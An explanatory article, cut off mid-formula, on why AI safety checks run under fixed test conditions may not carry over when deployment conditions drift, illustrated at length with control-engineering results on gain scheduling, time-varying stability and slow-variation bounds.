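# Why AI safety checks done at frozen conditions can fail when deployment conditions drift quickly

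## What is a safety check at frozen conditions?

A *frozen check* is a test or proof that holds a system's surroundings constant and usually starts the system afresh. Most AI safety checks are frozen checks. For example, a tester opens a new conversation with a chatbot, asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood thinner, and gets a clear warning, so the chatbot passes. Some weeks later, a user asks the same question in the same words, but after forty messages about unrelated topics. The model now receives the question at the end of a long conversation that wasn't part of the test, so the pass does not by itself show that the model will give the warning again.

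Control engineering, the discipline of keeping aircraft, engines and chemical plants operating as intended, has worked on the same problem since the 1960s and has exact answers to it. In both fields, the *operating condition* is whatever surrounds the system and can change during use. The *state* is what the system carries from one moment to the next. *Drift* is change in the operating condition during use, and the *drift rate* is how much the condition changes per unit of time, per turn or per step.

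| System | Operating condition | State | An example of drift | Drift rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Airspeed, altitude | The aircraft's motion: pitch angle, pitch rate | A climb from thick air into thin air | Change in airspeed or altitude per second |
| Hospital alert model | Patient mix, treatment habits, laboratory methods | Often none; in some designs, a patient's earlier readings | A new infection fills the wards | Change in the share of such patients per week |
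| Chatbot | What the user asks about, and why | The text of the conversation so far | Talk moves from cooking to medication | Change of subject per turn |
| AI agent | Available tools, files and permissions | The text so far, plus notes and files the agent has written | A tool stops working halfway through a task | Changes per step |

(An agent, in the last row, is a language model that acts through software tools to finish a task.)

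Operating condition and state are harder to separate for a chatbot than for an aircraft, because the air around an aircraft never becomes part of it. A user's message arrives from outside as part of the operating condition. By the next turn, it is in the context window, the text the model reads before each reply, and is therefore part of the state.

A related term in machine learning, *distribution shift*, means a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. Drift is the change over time that produces a shift, so only drift has a speed. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) follows the usual division into data drift, where the inputs change, and concept drift, where the relation between inputs and the right outputs changes. A flu season that brings more feverish patients causes data drift. A new drug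 that lowers fevers without curing the infection causes concept drift, because the same temperature reading now means something else.

### What evaluators hold still, and why

Evaluators usually begin by choosing a fixed set of prompts. In its system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), OpenAI describes Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations representative of the difficult cases in real use. Zhou recommends that teams building language models into medical or financial software use "golden query sets", collections of questions for checking factual accuracy.

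A single-turn test also clears the context, so the model sees one request with no earlier conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports single-turn and multi-turn results separately. Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests badly a little more often than other recent Claude models, but over several turns it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. On claude.ai, safety instructions in the system prompt (standing text that comes before every conversation) improved its handling of harmful requests in both formats. The result therefore depends on the operating condition, even when that condition stays fixed during the test.

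The check tests a fixed version of the model. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points in training, and its published evaluations come from the final snapshots unless it notes otherwise. One product name can cover several versions. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that its comparison figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures it published at launch.

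Finally, evaluators close off the environment. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends disabling internet access where a test does not need it and running the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. This is meant to prevent cheating, since a model with internet access may look up the benchmark's answers. The guide, produced by nine countries and the European Union, mostly concerns tests of what a model can do. It does not cover tests of safeguards, of agents or of how likely a model is to behave in a given way, though the Network considers many of its practices suitable for agents too.

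Even all this does not keep test conditions completely fixed. The International Network notes that the same prompt can produce different outputs with the randomness setting at zero, for instance because of how the provider's servers batch requests.

Freezing conditions helps evaluators repeat tests and compare models. The Network tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the prompt templates and every setting, because the logs may not be reproducible without them. If two models hold different conversations with different users, a gap between their scores may come from the users. Defense One (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies this principle in a voluntary testing programme, which gives models blind data and uses common metrics and scoring.

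Frozen checks also take fewer runs than checks that follow changing conditions. Suppose a chatbot can meet ten kinds of situation. Testing each one from a fresh start takes ten runs. Testing every sequence of five situations takes 100,000 runs (10⁵), even without varying how abruptly one situation changes to the next. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, although they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

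Evaluators know that a test at frozen conditions stands in for use under changing ones. The Network asks for *external validity*, meaning that results under test conditions carry over to the real world, and wants the test to resemble real use "as far as is practical". OpenAI went further in September 2026. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a correction saying that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. An evaluator cannot tell from either remark how far to trust a pass once conditions start to change, or whether the speed of the change matters. Control engineers have had to answer both questions, because they build whole machines from designs made for frozen conditions.

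### Gain scheduling

*Gain scheduling* means designing a controller for each of many fixed operating conditions and switching or blending between them in use. A controller's gains are the numbers that set how strongly it reacts to an error, such as how far to move the elevator when an aircraft's nose is one degree too high. Fast air pushes harder on a control surface than slow air, so one set of gains cannot serve the whole flight. *Guaranteed Properties of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-varying Plants* (Shamma and Athans, 1991) describes the procedure. The designer selects several operating points that cover the range, approximates the machine at each point by a linear model with constant coefficients (linear meaning that doubling a cause doubles its effect), designs a controller for each model, and interpolates the gains between points. *Gain Scheduling*, a set of Lund University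 lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, marks four such points for an aircraft on a chart of speed against altitude and shows the gains as curves over airspeed and altitude. In flight, the computer measures airspeed and altitude and looks up the corresponding gains. Jet engines, submarines and aircraft have all used controllers of this type.

The procedure treats the scheduled quantity as constant during design, but the quantity changes in use. Leith and Leithead, in *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design*, stress that a family of frozen systems differs mathematically from one system whose coefficients change, however similar the equations look. Good behaviour in every frozen system therefore need not carry over to the machine. Shamma and Athans warn that the assembled design may not even be stable, and that engineers typically inferred its properties from extensive computer simulations.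 To reduce the risk, practitioners follow a rule of thumb, "schedule on a slow variable", which *Gain Scheduling* (1992) traces back to fundamental control concepts. "Slow" is relative to the machine's own reactions. For example, fuel load is a comfortable choice for an aircraft because it falls over hours, while the aircraft settles within seconds. Theorists have tried to replace the rule with a *rate bound*, the largest drift rate at which a theorem still guarantees the behaviour found in the frozen checks.

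At each frozen point, the engineer first checks stability. A system is *stable* if it returns to its intended state after a small disturbance, as an aircraft should after a gust. If the model is linear with constant coefficients, the engineer can calculate whether it is stable. The motion after a gust is normally a sum of basic patterns, each governed by a number called an eigenvalue, which may be complex. The eigenvalue's real part determines whether the pattern grows or fades, and any imaginary part determines how fast it oscillates. With a real part of −0.5 per second, for example, the pattern shrinks to about 37% of its size every two seconds. If all the real parts are negative, every disturbance dies out as long as the operating condition stays constant.

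A disturbance in a stable system can grow before it shrinks. This happens when two patterns in the disturbance nearly cancel each other at first, and then one fades faster and no longer offsets the other. Temporary growth of this kind, in a system that is stable in the long run, is called *transient growth*. It may be harmless at a constant setting. Shamma and Athans, in *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants*, use it to explain how a machine that is stable at every fixed setting can become unstable when the setting moves. The changes in setting are timed so that the disturbance is always growing and never starts to decay.

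### Three causes of failure

A system that has passed its frozen checks can still fail in use, and the failures have different causes that call for different remedies.

A *coverage failure* happens because the system met a condition that was never tested. For example, a manufacturer tests an umbrella only in heavy rain, and the first gale turns it inside out. How quickly the wind rose makes no difference. Much of what Zhou calls instability is coverage failure. A provider releases a new version of its model, or someone updates the documents that an assistant searches, and the assistant's behaviour changes even though the rest of the product's code is the same. The old tests were sound, but they covered a different combination of model and documents.

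A *history failure* happens because of state built up earlier, however slowly conditions changed. A driver who reacts quickly in the morning brakes late after eleven hours on the same straight road, even though the road hasn't changed and a rested driver would have no trouble with it. The chatbot may likewise do worse after forty messages, depending on the model, and only tests with long conversations can show whether it does.

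In a *rate failure*, every condition passes its frozen check and slow change is harmless, but fast change breaks the system. A full cup of coffee on a train table can fail this way. The coffee lies level at any constant speed, whether 10 kilometres an hour or 200, and it stays in the cup while the train gathers speed over several minutes. But it spills when the train brakes hard. A tester who checked constant speeds one at a time would not find this problem, however many speeds they checked.

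Rate failure is the only one of the three that requires conditions to change quickly, so fixing it requires slower change or a system that responds faster. Testing under more conditions will fix a coverage failure, and clearing the system's state from time to time may fix a history failure.

An experimenter can often tell the causes apart by first putting a fresh system directly into the condition where the trouble occurred and holding it there. If the system fails, the problem is coverage. If it passes, the experimenter brings another fresh system to the same condition by the original route, but more slowly. Failure during this slower change suggests that history is the cause, while failure only during the fast change suggests that rate is. This second test is hard to arrange with chatbots, because spreading a change of subject over more turns also puts more text into the context window,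 so slower drift brings more history. The experimenter has to keep the number of turns and the amount of text the same, and vary only how abruptly the subject changes.

The speed of a change can matter only for a system that takes time to respond. A hospital model with fixed weights and no state gives the same output for the same patient record whether the ward changed overnight or over ten years, so the speed of the change cannot cause a failure in the model alone. But the people who track its errors and retrain it need time, perhaps months. Together, the model and its maintainers form a system with a state, and patients can change faster than that system can adapt.

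## How can a system be stable at every fixed setting and unstable when the setting moves?

Eigenvalues determine whether a linear system with constant coefficients is stable, but checking them can give the wrong answer when the coefficients change with time. In 1952, R. È. Vinograd published a pair of equations whose eigenvalues are −1 and −10 at every instant, yet some solutions grow without limit. In *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*, Josić and Rosenbaum note that Poincaré and Lyapunov apparently already knew of such systems, and that most authors present the examples without explaining how they were found. They trace the well-known examples to a single construction that needs only a two-by-two matrix and a rotation.

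### Vinograd's example

The state is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, which one can picture as a point on a sheet of paper. The intended state is the origin, where both numbers are zero, and a disturbance moves the point away from it. With the setting frozen, the point moves according to

x₁′ = −10x₁ + 12x₂ and x₂′ = −x₂,

where the prime means rate of change per second. In matrix form this is x′ = Bx, where B has rows (−10, 12) and (0, −1). The eigenvalues of B are −10 and −1, and each has its own direction. A point on the horizontal axis moves straight towards the origin and covers 63% of the remaining distance every tenth of a second. A point on the line through (4, 3) also moves straight in, but needs a full second to cover the same share. Every other displacement is a sum of these two patterns, so every disturbance dies out.

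The distance from the origin can rise before it falls, which is the transient growth described earlier. For example, the displacement (0, 1) equals one third of (4, 3) minus four thirds of (1, 0). These two parts have lengths of 1.67 and 1.33 and point in roughly opposite directions, so they largely cancel and leave a displacement of length 1. After 0.2 seconds the shorter part has almost gone, while the longer one has lost only 18% of its length, and the point is now 1.22 from the origin. After one second the distance is 0.61, and after three seconds it is 0.08. The largest temporary growth from any starting point is 23%, about 0.19 seconds after the disturbance.

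Josić and Rosenbaum give the exact condition for such growth when the eigenvalues are real and different. If δ is the angle between the two directions and p is the slower decay rate divided by the faster one, some disturbance grows at first if and only if

sin δ < (1 − p)/(1 + p).

Here the angle is about 37 degrees, so the left side is 0.6. With p = 0.1, the right side is about 0.82, so the condition holds. If the two directions were perpendicular, the left side would be 1 and no disturbance could grow, even briefly.

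In this example, the setting is an angle. The frozen system's motion can be drawn as arrows on a disc, each showing which way and how fast a point there would move. Turning the disc changes where the two special directions point, but not the decay rates along them. A tester who stops the disc at any angle therefore finds the same stable system, with eigenvalues −1 and −10 and the same harmless bump of up to 23%. The moving system is x′ = A(t)x with A(t) = R(t)BR(t)⁻¹, where R(t) is the rotation through the angle ωt. The drift rate is ω, in radians per second (a full turn is 6.28 radians). Vinograd's example has ω = −6, so the disc turns clockwise at almost one turn per second.

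The trick for solving it is to describe the point by its position on the disc. Let y be that position, so that x = R(t)y. Substituting this into x′ = A(t)x gives

R′y + Ry′ = RBy.

The rate of change of a rotation is R′ = RG, where G has rows (0, −ω) and (ω, 0). Cancelling R leaves

y′ = (B − G)y.

The coefficients are constant again, so the eigenvalues of B − G instead of B give the exact answer. At ω = −6, the matrix B − G has rows (−10, 6) and (6, −1). Its eigenvalues add up to −11 and multiply to −26, so they are 2 and −13. A rotation leaves distances unchanged, so x grows exactly as y does. One solution stays on the line through the origin and (1, 2) on the disc, and its distance from the origin grows like e²ᵗ, or about eightfold per turn.

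In the same example, the frozen system pushes a point on the line through the origin and (1, 2) outwards at a rate of 2 per second, its fastest growth in any direction, while turning the point clockwise at 6 radians per second. Growth occurs only within about 21 degrees on either side of that line. If the disc is still, the turning carries the point out of this sector in less than a fifth of a second, and the point then shrinks towards the origin. If the disc also turns clockwise at 6 radians per second, the sector moves with the point, and the growth never stops. *A Radial and Tangential Framework for Studying Transient Reactivity in Two-Dimensional Systems* (2025) calls the brief growth of a frozen system "transient reactivity" and identifies its accumulation as the critical mechanism behind examples of this type.

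### The band of dangerous speeds

At other speeds, B − G has rows (−10, 12 + ω) and (−ω, −1). Its eigenvalues add to −11, and their product is ω² + 12ω + 10. One eigenvalue is positive exactly when this product is negative, which happens when ω is between −6 − √26 and −6 + √26. So the system is unstable only if the disc turns clockwise at between about 0.90 and 11.10 radians per second. It is stable at any anticlockwise speed, because the product is then positive.

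Theorem 3.1 of Josić and Rosenbaum gives the general formula. If a matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂ can enlarge some disturbance, the unstable speeds lie between D − √(D² − λ₁λ₂) and D + √(D² − λ₁λ₂). D depends on the difference between the eigenvalues and on the angle between their directions. For Vinograd's matrix, D is −6, so his speed is at the centre of this range, where growth is fastest.

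| Clockwise speed of the disc (radians per second) | Long-run growth rate (per second) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.40 |
| 1 | +0.09 |
| 3 | +1.37 |
| 6 | +2 |
| 9 | +1.37 |
| 11 | +0.09 |
| 12 | −1 |
| 20 | −5.5 |

A negative rate means that disturbances die out. At 0.5 radians per second they still do, but more slowly than on a still disc, so rotation reduces stability even at speeds too low to cause instability. At 12 radians per second the system is as stable as on a still disc, and at 20 it is much more stable. At high speeds the point hardly moves relative to the paper during one turn, so it responds to the average of the arrows over all angles of the disc. The averaged system only turns disturbances and shrinks them at a rate of 5.5 per second, the mean of the two frozen decay rates.

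This is a rate failure, but the dangerous speeds have an upper limit as well as a lower one, so testing only the fastest expected change is not enough. The system would pass tests with the disc still, turning slowly at 0.5 and turning fast at 12, because all the speeds at which it fails lie between 0.5 and 12.

### What the eigenvalues leave out

Eight years after Vinograd, Markus and Yamabe met the same problem in *Global Stability Criteria for Differential Systems* (1960), while looking for conditions under which every solution of a system ends at one resting point. They gave an example to show that eigenvalues with negative real parts everywhere are not enough. It also fits on the turning disc, where B has rows (1/2, 1) and (−1, −1) and the clockwise speed is 1. The eigenvalues of B are (−1 ± i√7)/4, so on a still disc the point spirals inwards and its distance from the centre shrinks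 at an average rate of 0.25 per second. On the turning disc, B − G has rows (1/2, 0) and (0, −1), and a solution grows like e^(t/2). The system is unstable at clockwise speeds between about 0.29 and 1.71.

The size of the negative eigenvalues is a poor guide to how bad the instability can get. A lecture in Lund University's *Linear Systems, 2019* (2019) uses a matrix with rows (−1, M) and (0, −1), whose eigenvalues both equal −1 for any value of M. When the system is rotated at one radian per second in the right direction, it becomes unstable once M exceeds 2, with a growth rate of √(M − 1) − 1. That rate is 2 per second when M = 10 and 9 per second when M = 101, but checking only the frozen eigenvalues would not distinguish the two cases.

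Smooth rotation isn't necessary for instability either. *Instability in linear cooperative systems of ordinary differential equations* (2014) covers systems in which an increase in one quantity never pushes another down. In its example, the system switches between two stable matrices at regular intervals, and sudden changes in the directions of the eigenvectors cause the instability.

All these systems can become unstable only because their frozen behaviour enlarges some disturbances for a while. Shamma and Athans measure this enlargement with an overshoot number m. If m = 1, with disturbances measured the same way at every setting, no frozen system ever enlarges a disturbance, and the setting can move at any speed without causing instability. Testers can measure m at frozen settings, so frozen checks can reveal more than the eigenvalues alone. A larger m doesn't prove that the moving system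 fails, because the growth phases must also line up, with each one beginning in the direction where the last one left the state. In Vinograd's disc, they line up at 6 radians per second but not at 12, although m is the same.

If the setting repeats in a cycle, an engineer can determine stability exactly by following disturbances through one full cycle and checking whether any of them ends up larger. This method is called Floquet analysis. *On the Practical Impact of Local Linear Instabilities in Entropy-Stable Schemes* (2026) applies it to a current problem in numerical simulation. Earlier studies had taken snapshots of a changing flow and treated any eigenvalue with a positive real part as a sign that errors would grow unphysically. According to the paper, such snapshots do not determine growth, because the eigenvectors may rotate while transient growth is under way. The concern in that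 field was that the frozen check raised false alarms.

### Unstable at every instant, stable in motion

*A note on stability of linear time-varying systems* (Wu, 1974) gives an example of such a false alarm. Josić and Rosenbaum show that it also fits on the disc, with rows (−5.5, 7.5) and (7.5, −5.5) and again ω = −6. The frozen eigenvalues are 2 and −13, so with the disc held at any angle, almost every disturbance eventually grows. On the turning disc, B − G has rows (−5.5, 1.5) and (13.5, −5.5), with eigenvalues −1 and −10, so every disturbance dies out. These are the eigenvalues of Vinograd's example with the frozen and moving systems exchanged. The same calculation as before shows that Wu's system is stable whenever the disc turns faster than √26, or about 5.1 radians per second, in either direction. The frozen system enlarges a disturbance only in a sector around its growing direction,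 and within that sector it turns the disturbance at no more than 5.1 radians per second. A faster disc therefore carries the sector away from the disturbance. At 6 radians per second, almost every disturbance ends up close to the line through (1, 3) on the disc. This line is just outside the sector, and the frozen system shrinks disturbances there at 1 per second.

Moving the setting cannot stabilise every unstable system. A theorem of Abel, Jacobi and Liouville, taught at Lund University, describes how the volume of a small patch of starting points changes as the points move. For a two-number state, volume means area, which grows or shrinks at a rate equal to the sum of the eigenvalues. For Wu's matrix the sum is −11, so the patch shrinks quickly even though some of its points move outwards on a still disc. If both eigenvalues had positive real parts at every setting, the patch would always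 expand, and no motion of the setting could bring all its points to the origin.

An upside-down pendulum is a physical system related to Wu's example. It falls over if its pivot is still but can stay upright if the pivot shakes up and down fast enough. By the approximate condition in the Lund lecture, a pendulum 20 centimetres long, with a pivot that moves one centimetre each way, needs a pivot acceleration of about thirty times gravity, which takes roughly thirty shakes per second.

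Ferraro, Grilletta and colleagues (2026), in *Will a time-varying complex system be stable?*, find that random variation in the interactions within a large system can stabilise it. A fixed share of the eigenvalues has positive real parts at every moment, but the unstable directions keep shifting, so the system never stays in one long enough for a disturbance to grow without limit. A frozen check can therefore reject a stable system as well as pass an unstable one.

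### A controller that passes every frozen check

Vinograd and Wu chose their matrices to make a mathematical point, and an engineer might doubt that a sensible design would ever behave in this way. Shamma and Athans answered that doubt with a counterexample from gain scheduling, which appears in their 1992 article *Gain Scheduling*. The machine to be controlled, which engineers call the plant, is

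1/(s² + 0.2s + 1 + 0.5θ).

This is control engineers' shorthand for a weight on a spring with friction:

y″ + 0.2y′ + (1 + 0.5θ)y = u,

where y is the position of the weight and u is the force that the controller applies. The operating condition θ varies between −1 and 1, so the stiffness of the spring varies between 0.5 and 1.5. For every fixed θ the uncontrolled weight swings back and forth, and its swings shrink slowly, at 0.1 per second.

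The controller uses a standard method called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) design. It keeps a running estimate of the plant's state from the measured position and calculates the force from that estimate. It also adds up past errors, so a constant load cannot leave the weight permanently off target. The designer recalculates the gains for each value of θ. The Lund slides *Gain Scheduling* point out that the frozen loop gain, the combined effect of controller and plant on a signal going once round the loop, is then the same for every θ. The safety margins, meaning the extra amplification or delay the loop can take before it becomes unstable, are therefore the same too, which is about as good a result as a design can get on frozen checks.

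*Gain-Scheduled LQG Controller*, an example in MathWorks' documentation for its engineering software MATLAB, rebuilds the design so that anyone can run it. At each frozen θ, the weight moves to a new target position in less than a second, with no overshoot or remaining error. The response looks much the same when θ varies slowly, as cos(0.02t), but the system becomes unstable when θ varies 100 times as fast, as cos(2t).

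The slow run is weaker evidence than it looks, because it lasts only ten seconds. In that time cos(0.02t) falls from 1 to 0.98, so the stiffness hardly changes. A full cycle would take more than five minutes. The fast run lasts a hundred seconds and covers the whole range of θ about thirty times. The argument that slow change is safe therefore rests on theorems, which the next section explains, rather than on the slow run.

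### Resonance from a varying parameter

The value cos(2t) is dangerous because the spring's natural frequency is 1 radian per second at θ = 0, and θ varies at exactly twice that frequency. Rauch's *Parametric Resonance* shows how changes in stiffness can make a swing grow, using an example that alternates between a stiff spring, x″ + 4x = 0, and a soft one, 4x″ + x = 0. A weight released at a distance of 1 on the stiff spring passes the centre at a speed of 2. If the soft spring takes over at that moment, the weight travels a distance of 4 before it stops. The stiff spring then takes over again and brings the weight back to the centre at a speed of 8. The distance quadruples with every half-swing, although neither spring alone would increase it. With a little friction, each spring is stable on its own, but alternating between them still produces growth.

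Children on a playground swing can do the same thing. *Self-oscillation* (2011) describes how they stand up as the swing nears the bottom of its arc and crouch as it reaches the top. The swing passes the bottom twice per cycle, so they stand and crouch at twice its frequency. Physicists call this parametric resonance because a changing parameter of the system, rather than an outside push, drives the motion. The wider the arc, the more energy each cycle adds, so the motion grows exponentially. Fowler's *Parametric Resonance* adds that an oscillator exactly at rest stays at rest, however its stiffness varies. A test that starts from that state and adds no disturbance would therefore miss the instability.

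Fowler's derivation, which follows the physicist Lev Landau, also gives the speed of growth. Leave out friction for a moment and let the stiffness be 1 + h cos 2t, with h = 0.5 for Shamma and Athans's plant. Write the motion as

y = a cos t + b sin t,

where a and b change slowly. Multiplying cos 2t by cos t or sin t gives one term at the natural frequency and one at three times that frequency. The faster term has little effect on the weight, so the derivation drops it. The remaining terms give

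a′ = −(h/4)b and b′ = −(h/4)a.

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that a − b grows at the rate h/4, and adding them shows that a + b shrinks at the same rate. In the growing part of the motion, the spring is stiff on the way in and soft on the way out, as in Rauch's example. Almost any disturbance contains some of this growing motion.

Friction removes 0.1 per second, so the estimated growth rate of the uncontrolled plant is

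0.5/4 − 0.1 = 0.025 per second.

At this rate, a disturbance doubles about every 28 seconds and grows about twelvefold in 100 seconds. This growth only narrowly overcomes friction. If the stiffness varied by less than 0.4 in either direction, friction would make the disturbance die out.

This system also has a band of dangerous speeds. Garanin (2015), in *Parametric resonance*, derives the band's width for an oscillator with friction. With this plant's numbers, the band runs from about 1.85 to 2.15 radians per second. Weaker resonances exist at lower frequencies, such as 1 radian per second, but this plant has enough friction to suppress them. The uncontrolled plant therefore fails in a much narrower range than Vinograd's disc, and a tester who tried only θ = cos(t) and θ = cos(3t) would find nothing wrong.

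Such resonance is easy to produce in a laboratory. In *A Magnetic Torsional Pendulum for Exploring Forced Resonance*, Xie, Wu and Shi (2026) hang a magnet on thin threads between electric coils. A steady magnetic field acts as the spring, and a second field varies its strength. The motion obeys the same equation as the uncontrolled plant. The theoretical threshold is h = 2/Q, where Q is the quality factor, which is higher when friction is lower. Shamma and Athans's plant has Q = 5, so its threshold is 0.4. The magnet has a Q of about 195, so varying the spring's strength by roughly 1% should be enough. Xie and colleagues explain that the linear equation stops being accurate at large angles and the pendulum's swings settle at a finite size, but an engineer cannot count on that size being small enough for a machine to survive.

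### Why the controller does not stop it

The controller brings the weight to its target in under a second, yet a disturbance that takes 28 seconds to double can still grow. MathWorks notes that the controller cancels the plant's slow swinging at frozen values of θ. This means the controller shapes its response to a command so that the command never sets off the swinging. It does not damp the swinging, so a swing that starts for some other reason still dies out only at the plant's own rate.

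In this design, the slow swinging remains in the error of the controller's estimate. With the settings that MathWorks lists, this error follows almost the same equation as the uncontrolled weight. At constant θ, it shrinks at 0.1 per second, and a command to move to a new position does not excite it, so it does not appear in the frozen step responses. With θ = cos(2t), it grows at close to the rate estimated above. Because the controller acts on its estimate, the growing error produces a growing force on the weight.

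The rule "schedule on a slow variable" is therefore harder to apply than it sounds. θ completes a cycle in about three seconds, which is fast compared with the ten seconds the estimate's error takes to shrink to 37% of its size. An engineer who judged the system by its frozen step response might miss this, because that response settles in less than a second and makes θ look fairly slow. The scheduling variable has to change slowly relative to everything the system carries from one moment to the next, including state that the usual tests do not show.

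Shamma and Athans also show that two controllers can behave identically at every fixed setting but differently when the setting moves. Suppose one controller stores an accumulated correction as a force, and another stores it as a multiple of the spring's current stiffness. At a fixed stiffness, the conversion between the two is constant, so both produce the same output for every input. If the stiffness then doubles, the number stored in the second controller represents twice the force, although no new error has occurred. To stay equivalent to the first, the second controller would need an extra term that adjusts its stored number whenever the stiffness changes. That term is zero while the stiffness is constant, so a frozen test cannot reveal that it is missing. Shamma and Athans observe that designers had traditionally ignored this choice of what to store, even though it may determine whether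 the system is stable when the setting moves.

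## How slowly must conditions change for a frozen check to hold?

Vinograd's disc becomes unstable at 0.90 radians per second, but the method used to find that figure works only because the disc turns at a constant speed. An aircraft climbs, levels off and descends irregularly, so its engineers need a rate bound that holds for any path. In 1963, H. H. Rosenbrock proved that if the frozen systems are all stable by a clear margin, the moving system is stable too, provided that it changes slowly enough. His argument didn't give a number for "slowly enough". Desoer (1969), in *Slowly varying system ẋ = A(t)x*, obtained explicit bounds. Shamma and Athans (1987), in *Stability and Robustness of Slowly Time-Varying Linear Systems*, derived a bound for use in gain scheduling that requires only two numbers from the frozen checks.

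### The slow-variation theorem

The system is x′ = A(t)x, where the matrix A(t) changes smoothly with the operating condition. Freeze the matrix at any value A it takes. The matrix e^(As) then carries a disturbance forward by s seconds, and |e^(As)| is the largest factor by which any disturbance can have grown in that time. Suppose that two numbers m and λ satisfy

|e^(As)| ≤ m e^(−λs)

for every frozen A and every s. Choose a decay rate η between 0 and λ. Theorem 2.1 of Shamma and Athans states that if

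|dA/dt| ≤ (λ − η)²/(4m ln m)

at all times, then every disturbance of the moving system satisfies |x(t)| ≤ m e^(−ηt)|x(0)|. The moving system is therefore stable, although it may recover more slowly than the frozen ones.

The number λ is the speed of recovery. It is squared, so a system that recovers twice as fast can tolerate four times the rate of change if m stays the same. The number m limits transient growth relative to the falling curve e^(−λs), so it can exceed the largest growth that a tester would see. For Vinograd's disc, no disturbance ever grows by more than 23%, but with λ = 1 the smallest possible m is 5/3. This is because the displacement (0, 1) has length 1, but its slowly fading part has length 1.67 and is eventually all that remains.

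With λ = 1 and η = 0, the limit on |dA/dt| is about 2.4 when m = 1.1, 0.18 when m = 2 and 0.011 when m = 10. The limit grows without bound as m approaches 1, because ln m approaches zero. At m = 1, no frozen system enlarges a disturbance, and there is no limit on how fast A can change.

The theorem limits only how fast conditions change. Shamma and Athans stress that the total change may be large, so an aircraft can go from sea level to its ceiling if it climbs slowly enough.

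### How the proof works

The proof compares the drifting system with one that changes in steps. It divides time into intervals of T seconds and holds the matrix A fixed during each interval at its value from the start of that interval. If A changes at a rate of at most k, the held matrix differs from the true one by at most kT.

A lemma bounds how much this error can slow recovery. If a matrix satisfies the frozen condition with m and λ, and an error of size at most ε is added to it, disturbances still decay at a rate of at least λ − mε. The ε is multiplied by m because the error keeps creating new disturbances of up to ε times the present one, and each of these can grow by a factor of m before it fades.

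Over one piece, the distance from the intended state therefore changes by a factor of at most

m e^(−(λ − mkT)T).

To decay at rate η overall, this factor must be no larger than e^(−ηT). Taking logarithms and solving for k gives

k ≤ (λ − η)/(mT) − (ln m)/(mT²).

We can choose any length T for the pieces, since they exist only in the proof. Very short pieces bring in the factor m too often, and very long ones leave the held matrix badly out of date. The best choice is T = 2 ln m/(λ − η), and substituting it into the inequality gives the theorem's bound. With this T, the error from holding the matrix fixed uses at most half of the spare recovery speed λ − η, and the other half cancels the factor m.

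### The bound for the turning disc

To apply the theorem to Vinograd's disc, one also needs |dA/dt|. Turning the disc leaves part of the matrix unchanged and rotates only the part that stretches one direction while squeezing the perpendicular one. That part has size 7.5 and returns to its starting position after half a turn, so the matrix changes at the rate 2 × 7.5 × |ω| = 15|ω|. With m = 5/3, λ = 1 and η = 0, the condition is

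15|ω| ≤ 1/(4 × 5/3 × ln(5/3)) = 0.294,

or |ω| ≤ 0.0196 radians per second. Instability begins at 0.901, so the theorem is safe but about 46 times too cautious. Choosing a smaller λ, which allows a smaller m, improves the bound by less than 1%.

The guaranteed decay rate is also conservative. A guarantee of η = 0.5, half the frozen rate, requires the disc to turn four times more slowly, at 0.0049 radians per second. The exact calculation for a clockwise turn at that speed gives a decay rate of 0.99.

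The bound is conservative in large part because it includes the factor m in every piece. At the limiting speed, each piece lasts 1.02 seconds, and the disc turns just over one degree in that time. The proof allows for a disturbance that starts every piece in the direction where it can grow most. But by the end of a piece, the frozen motion has carried the disturbance close to the slow direction, and one degree of rotation is too little to return it to the direction of greatest growth. Shamma and Athans acknowledge that their bound does not account for whether the growth phases line up.

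Hill and Ilchmann (2009), in *Exponential stability of time-varying linear systems*, obtained a sharper result from the same two numbers. They did not cut time into pieces. They wrote an inequality for the size of the disturbance, rescaled time to remove as many constants as possible, and compared the result with an equation they could solve. Their condition for stability is

|dA/dt| < λ²/(m ln m) if m is at most 2, and |dA/dt| < λ²/(m ln 2) if m is larger.

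This allows four times the speed when m is at most 2, and about thirteen times when m = 10. For the disc, the limit rises to 0.078 radians per second, which is still less than a tenth of the true limit.

MathWorks' slow run, θ = cos(0.02t), was too short to show lasting stability, but the theorems can help assess it. Without the controller, the spring's swings fade at λ = 0.1 per second. With the weight's position and speed as the state, m is 1.46 over the whole range of stiffness. For this uncontrolled spring, Shamma and Athans's bound guarantees stability under θ = cos(Ωt) only up to Ω = 0.009, which does not cover the slow run, but Hill and Ilchmann's bound reaches 0.037 and does. The error in the controller's estimate follows almost the same equation, so this is fairly good evidence about the controlled system too.

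### Rare jumps

A limit on |dA/dt| at every instant rules out sudden changes, however rare. An aircraft that drops its cargo loses mass in a second and may then fly for hours without another such change. *Unified stability criteria for slowly time-varying and switched linear systems*, by Gao, Liberzon and colleagues (2018), covers such cases by limiting the total change. The total adds up all the smooth change in the matrix and the sizes of all its jumps. The system is stable if, over every interval of T seconds,

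total change ≤ μT + α, with μ < 2λ³/(Lm⁶),

where L is the largest size that A reaches. The constant α can be any fixed number, so it leaves room for bursts, and only the long-run average μ has to be small.

But the sixth power of m makes this guarantee very weak. For Vinograd's disc, L is about 15.6, and the guarantee covers average speeds only up to 0.0004 radians per second, about a fiftieth of the limit for steady turning.

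A simpler method gives much better results if the system rests between jumps. Suppose the disc stands still for at least T seconds, jumps to any other angle, rests again, and so on. Each rest multiplies a disturbance by at most m e^(−λT). This is less than 1 if

T > (ln m)/λ,

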